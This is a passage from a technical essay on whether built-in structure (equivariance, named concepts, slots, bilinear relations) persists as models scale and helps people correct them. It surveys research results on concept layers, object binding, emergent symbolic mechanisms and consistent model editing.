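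AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers limited support for Sutton's view. AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built into the part that positions the atoms, and AlphaFold 3 did not. According to *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in equivariant designs and used data augmentation instead. But AlphaFold 3 also changed much else, and it kept other specialized structure, such as an explicit representation of how each pair of building blocks relates. It shows that a leading system can drop one kind of structure, but not how much that structure would have helped an otherwise identical model.

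In a more controlled comparison, Brehmer and colleagues trained an equivariant transformer and an ordinary one to predict how solid objects fall and collide. The equivariant model did better with little data, though data augmentation largely closed that gap. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model was ahead by a similar factor at every compute budget they tested, over a thousandfold range, so the offset was fixed, as in the earlier case, but favored structure.

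Two details complicate the result. The researchers counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant software used the hardware inefficiently. The ordinary transformer also had a lot of built-in structure. Half of its attention heads could attend only within a single object, and its output moved each object as one rigid piece. Forcing objects to stay rigid improved performance substantially, so even the "general" model relied on built-in objects, which are on Sutton's list.

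In chemistry, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) compared four kinds of network trained on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and forces. The designs ranged from one with no rotational symmetry to one that tracks detailed geometric quantities as they rotate. The more symmetry a design built in, the faster its error fell with compute. The ranking held when the researchers measured training time on identical hardware, which answers the main objection to the earlier study. However, the models were small enough to fit on one graphics chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, and the study left out plain transformers because they trained unstably at larger sizes.

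Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried training the unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry, but this did not give the same benefit as building the symmetry in. Concept layers also depend on penalties rather than hard constraints, since a loss on labels encourages a unit to mean "investing" but cannot guarantee it.

The physical results don't carry over easily to named concepts. A rotation rule is exactly true, so a network never has to work around it as it learns more. Sutton's warning applies more strongly to a list of 33,000 topics, because the list is one rough way of dividing up the world's text and a more capable model may find a better one.

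None of these studies tried to correct a model, but the equation above implies that corrections would transfer across rotations, because it holds for any network weights. If someone retrains an equivariant network to fix the forces on a molecule in one orientation, the fix applies exactly to every rotated copy, and so do any new errors it introduces. An ordinary network would have to learn the correction for other orientations from further examples. The symmetry doesn't help find the mistake in the network, though. A chemist who knows that the force on one atom is wrong has no named part to adjust, because apart from its symmetry the network is as dense as any other.

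## Does structure persist or dissolve as models grow?

A built-in part helps people correct a model only as long as the model keeps using it. A larger model might make more of its predictions without using its named parts, or it might lose out to systems that lack such parts. Dense models might also develop similar structure on their own, which would make building it in less important.

### How much of Steerling's output passes through its concepts

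Besides the loss in capability, Guide Labs tracked four measures of how well the concept layer worked. It fitted a curve to each measure across its small diffusion models with concepts, then used the curves to predict the values for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | What it tests | Better if | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the model detects the labeled concepts in new text | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
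| Independence loss | How much the known and discovered concepts overlap | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | The concepts' share of the output scores | Higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | How well the words a concept promotes fit its name, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with compute. On the fitted curve, the concepts' share of the output rises from about 71 percent at the smallest compute budget to 82 percent at the largest. Steerling-8B continues the trend at 87.6 percent but falls short of the prediction. Its residual channel supplied 12.4 percent of the output, about 50 percent more than the predicted 8.1 percent.

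The share also counts the unlabeled, discovered concepts:

share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

In the earlier example, the score for the token "shares" was the sum of 2.0 from the known concepts, 1.1 from the discovered ones and 0.4 from the residual channel, so the concepts' share is 3.1 / 3.5, or 0.89. If the known concepts had supplied 0.1 and the discovered ones 3.0, the share would be the same, but a person working with the named concepts could change almost nothing. The absolute values cause another problem. If the three parts were 5, −5 and 1, the share would be 0.91, even though the concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the residual channel.

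The discovered concepts probably account for some of the rise, because they are trained to reproduce whatever the known concepts leave out. When the company compressed only the discovered concepts' vectors in one small experiment, the combined share dropped from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the alignment of the known concepts stayed the same. The share of the known concepts alone would be a better measure for correction. Removing the residual channel would force the combined share to 1, but doing so reduced capability too much.

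There is better evidence that the known concepts keep their meanings. For most of the first training stage, the program replaced about half of the predicted concept values with the true ones. When the company phased out these replacements early in a small model, alignment stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. In Steerling-8B, it waited until the second stage to phase them out, and alignment held at 3.77. The company was still using labels to train the concept values at that point, so this doesn't show that the meanings would survive further training without labels.

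### Entanglement that small runs did not show

Steerling-8B's known and discovered concepts stayed largely separate for the first two thirds of the initial training stage. Then the independence loss rose sharply, to a peak of about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes this to two schedules that overlapped late in the run, when the program was masking most of the text and the model was relying more on its own predicted concepts. The problem had not appeared in the company's small test runs.

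Entanglement makes corrections weaker. Suppose the known concept "investing" adds 1.6 to the score for "shares", and a discovered concept that carries the same information adds 0.8. Setting "investing" to zero then removes only two thirds of their combined effect.

A revised penalty in the second stage reduced the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55. Both figures are below the predicted 2.19, but this measure is not very stable. In the small models, the final phase of training alone reduced the loss by a factor of 3 to 10. The measure also detects only linear relationships, so the two groups of concepts could still share information in other ways.

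Some of Steerling-8B's concept vectors must overlap, although the company argues that its design avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned vector. The model has 134,928 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. By the formula given earlier for the minimum overlap, at least one pair must overlap by 0.015 or more. The compression also confines the 101,196 discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, which raises the minimum for their most overlapping pair to 0.06. Names make these directions easier to find, but a change along one can still affect others.

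Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) is an early example of features moving out of sight. The researchers wanted more units in a transformer to have a single recognizable meaning, so they changed the activation function to

outputᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

With the new function, four units with values of 4, 1, 1 and 1 produce about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. This favors features that have a unit to themselves over features spread across many units. More units became readable, but the model performed well only after the researchers added a step that rescales the layer's output, which can make small values large again. They suspected that the new function made some features easier to read by hiding others more deeply. Steerling's design at least shows how much of each score comes from the residual channel, though not what information that channel carries.

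### Segmentation models against slots

Slots face a different threat, because other systems now do their main job better. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, April 2025) compared three slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, which outline every object in a picture. It used artificial scenes made from about 1,000 scanned objects, with 3 to 10 objects in each Movi-C scene and 11 to 23 in each Movi-E scene.

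In the table, "grouping" is the adjusted Rand index used for slot attention, which ignores the background. "Fit" measures how closely the best mask for each object matches its true outline. Both have a maximum of 100.

| Model | Movi-C, grouping | Movi-C, fit | Movi-E, grouping | Movi-E, fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
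| DINOSAUR, fine-tuned on these scenes | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models performed much better without any training on these scenes. The difference in how closely the masks fit the objects matters most for correction, because if a mask includes part of the floor, moving the object also moves that part of the floor.

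This result only partly favours unstructured systems. HQES and SAM learned from pictures in which the objects were already outlined, while slot models learn without outlines, so those outlines may account for much of the gap. The method Rubinstein and colleagues propose also keeps objects separate. It cuts each object out of the picture, puts it on a grey background and encodes it on its own. A person can see a bad mask and redraw it, which isn't possible with a slot vector, and doing so doesn't change the other objects' encodings. However, each encoding is still a dense vector, so changing only an object's colour is no easier than with a slot.

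The researchers then tested whether cutting out objects helps a classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. One version of the program chose to classify the cut-out on which five classifiers were most certain. The other chose the cut-out most likely to produce the correct label, which isn't possible in practice because it requires already knowing that label. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and for Waterbirds they cover only the combination of bird and background that the model handled worst.

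| Masks | How the program chose | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6 | 91.9 |
| Slots (fine-tuned DINOSAUR) | Certainty | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| HQES | Certainty | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Slots (fine-tuned DINOSAUR) | Correct label | 92.1 | 93.8 |
| HQES | Correct label | 96.0 | 95.2 |

With the realistic choice, the masks improved results slightly on Waterbirds and made them worse on ImageNet-9. The results based on the correct label are probably too optimistic, because the program could pick the wrong object if that object happened to produce the right answer. Rubinstein and colleagues use these results only to judge the masks, and they say choosing the relevant object remains a key challenge. A person could make that choice, and they suggest research on this kind of human feedback.

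The best argument for slots is that they don't need pictures with the objects outlined, which may be scarce in specialized fields. Kapl and colleagues also found that slots help when the network that reads them is small. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that researchers should use whatever labels exist, and that even infants learn from motion and depth as well as still images. They add that segmentation models can handle any number of objects. Work on slots has continued. *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to remove the fixed limit on their number, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) studies how to merge them.

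### Object binding in dense vision models

Dense vision models may already keep track of objects without slots. A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell from two of these vectors, *x* and *y*, whether the patches belong to the same object. The best probe multiplies the vectors together:

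score = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

Here σ turns the result into a probability. To see why multiplication helps, suppose patches of one object have the value 1 and patches of another have −1. The product is then 1 for any two patches of the same object and −1 otherwise. The sum would be 2 or −2 for the same object and 0 for different objects, so no single threshold could separate the two cases.

Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. The table shows the accuracy at each model's best layer.

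| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 86.7 |
| DINOv2, base | 87.5 |
| DINOv2, large | 90.2 |
| DINOv2, giant | 88.8 |
| Trained on image labels, large | 84.2 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions), large | 82.9 |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches), large | 76.3 |

The type of training mattered more than model size. The four DINOv2 models showed no steady trend with size, while MAE had learned little about which image patches belong together. This information can also fade across a model's layers. In a test picture with several similar red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished one car from another, but later layers increasingly represented them all as the same.

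Li and colleagues also tried something close to a correction by replacing the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses with the average for the patch's true object. After they retrained the output layer, a score for separating individual objects rose from 35.1 to 37.0 percent. Shuffling that part among patches lowered the score to 28.2 percent. The model therefore holds useful information about objects that people can adjust, but the gain was small. The experiment did not test whether someone could delete or alter one object without affecting the others.

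The overall accuracy can hide many errors on pairs of patches from the same object, because they make up only 27.4 percent of all pairs. If all the best probe's errors were on those pairs, it would miss more than a third of them. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal weakens as two patches of the same object get farther apart. It is also less reliable at separating objects of the same kind and weaker for large objects, so selecting all of a bus this way would be harder than selecting a cup.

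### Symbols that nobody built in

Language models can develop something like symbols as well. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B patterns of arbitrary words, such as "cat tin cat, oak pen oak, sun map". The next word should be "sun", because each group follows the pattern ABA. Under the pattern ABB it would be "map". The model was right 95 percent of the time, and the researchers traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

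1. Heads in early layers compare the words in each group and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Heads in middle layers use the earlier groups to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Heads in late layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished group.

Copying these heads' activations from one prompt to another shifted the model toward the answer the three steps predict. Switching off the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas switching off the least important heads in the same layers did so only after nearly all heads were off. The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also carry some information about the particular words, similar to leakage in a concept bottleneck.

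To find out where such roles come from, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on similar patterns. They calculated the average activation for each role and swapped the roles at one word:

new activation = old activation − average for A + average for B

They then measured the flip rate, which is how often the model gave exactly the answer that the other pattern requires. It depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

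| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 2 patterns, 50 words | 0% |
| 2 patterns, 100 words | 5% |
| 10 patterns, 100 words | 95% |
| 2 patterns, 500 words or more | Close to 100% |

The model trained on 2 patterns and 100 words solved new problems correctly, but swapping the roles rarely worked. In another experiment, where each word always appeared in the same role during training, accuracy on similar problems stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate dropped from 98 percent to nearly zero. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a dense model has a role that someone could edit.

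The network's design mattered much less. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 percent, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to learn the task. This is encouraging for large language models, which learn from very varied text. But the tasks were tiny, and the small transformers developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama. The flip rate also measures only whether the change affects the intended answer, not whether it affects others.

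### The case that dense representations are disorganized

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance implies good internal structure. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge in several disconnected places. It is entangled if behaviors that should be independent influence each other.

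A network would be harder to correct if it handled the same concept separately in different contexts, or if one part of it affected unrelated behaviors. Suppose a network handles leap years separately for calendars and for loan interest. Correcting how it handles them for calendars would not correct the loan calculations. If the part that handles calendar leap years also affected how the network writes dates, the correction would change that too.

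*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* draws on observations from neuroevolution, which develops networks through mutation and selection. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in terms of interventions, noting that two networks can agree on ordinary inputs but respond differently when someone changes their internal values. The networks Li and Webb trained on words with fixed roles are a good example. Their results also suggest that disorganization isn't inevitable, because training on more varied data produced roles that could be swapped reliably. It is still unclear whether large models are mostly organized or mostly fractured, and the answer may differ between kinds of knowledge.

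### Edits that reach their logical consequences

The clearest link between emergent structure and correction comes from *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, in which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 206 million parameters on facts about invented families, such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". The data covered 1,000 families of ten people each and eight relations, such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, the training text left out who the fathers and mothers were, but the model could still infer this from the other facts. For example, if someone is a woman's son, she is his mother.

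Language models often fail at this kind of reversal. The researchers trained 27 models, varying the weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but those with weight decay below 1 all did poorly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some still failed and others were almost always right.

In the successful models, the middle layers represented relations in a bilinear form. Each person has a vector and each relation has a matrix, and a fact is true if multiplying them gives a high score:

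score(husband of *a* is *b*) = aᵀ M b

Swapping the rows and columns of *M* gives Mᵀ, the matrix for the reverse relation, and bᵀMᵀa always equals aᵀMb. So if an edit to Emily's vector gives "Emily's husband is Marcus" a high score, "Marcus's wife is Emily" must get the same score. Multiplying two matrices combines their relations, so the matrices for "mother" and "husband" together give "father". Probes based on this form identified the right person more than 95 percent of the time at the best layers, compared with 33 percent for guessing within the family. In the models that failed at reversal, neither this form nor two simpler ones fitted well.

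Kim and colleagues then made 50 separate edits to each model. Each edit gave one woman a new husband by fine-tuning a single matrix in one layer. They tested whether the model's answers also changed about the husband's wife, the children's father and the husband's children, and stayed the same about other facts, such as who the children's brothers were.

Nearly all the edits took effect, whether or not the model had the bilinear form. The edits usually carried over to related facts in models with this form, but almost never in the others. They also did less damage to unrelated facts in the bilinear models. In a simple memory, by contrast, more overlap between keys increases both the transfer to related facts and the damage to unrelated ones.

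Across the models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe explained 94 percent of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.939). Much of that could reflect the difference between the group of models that had learned how family relations work and the group that hadn't. The researchers also did not remove the bilinear structure from a working model to see whether transfer disappeared. The association is strong, and the algebra gives a plausible reason for it, but something else that the successful models learned could be responsible for the transfer.

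Finding a structure is not enough to determine where to make a correction. The bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9, but the best layers to edit were 1 to 4. Gu and colleagues similarly found that most of the neurons behind a coding mistake were not the best ones to change.

### Whether this extends to large language models

Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models store facts in this form, and they doubt that a single form covers all knowledge. One reason for caution is how much weight decay they needed. At each step, weight decay shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. At the lowest setting that worked for them, this fraction was at least 0.0003, about seven times the peak in Steerling-8B's initial training (0.00004). But Li and Webb used no weight decay, and varied data was enough to produce roles that they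 could swap. The variety of ordinary text might have a similar effect on facts.

Changing a real fact also affects related facts less predictably. In the invented families, a mother's husband is always the father of her children. If a real woman remarries, her children's father stays the same, so an edit to her husband that also changed their father would cause spillover. If the original record named the wrong husband, the father may need correcting too. The bilinear form can extend an edit to related facts, but it can't distinguish a remarriage from a corrected error.

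Existing experiments on larger models don't settle the question. When Ye and colleagues' edits carried over to implied facts, the model had usually recalled the edited fact in writing and reasoned from it, which doesn't require the bilinear form. A better test would fit relation matrices to a large pretrained model, edit facts from many relations, and ask about the consequences without letting the model reason first. If edits transferred better for relations that the matrices fitted well, people could check how a dense model stores a fact to judge whether a weight edit is likely to work.
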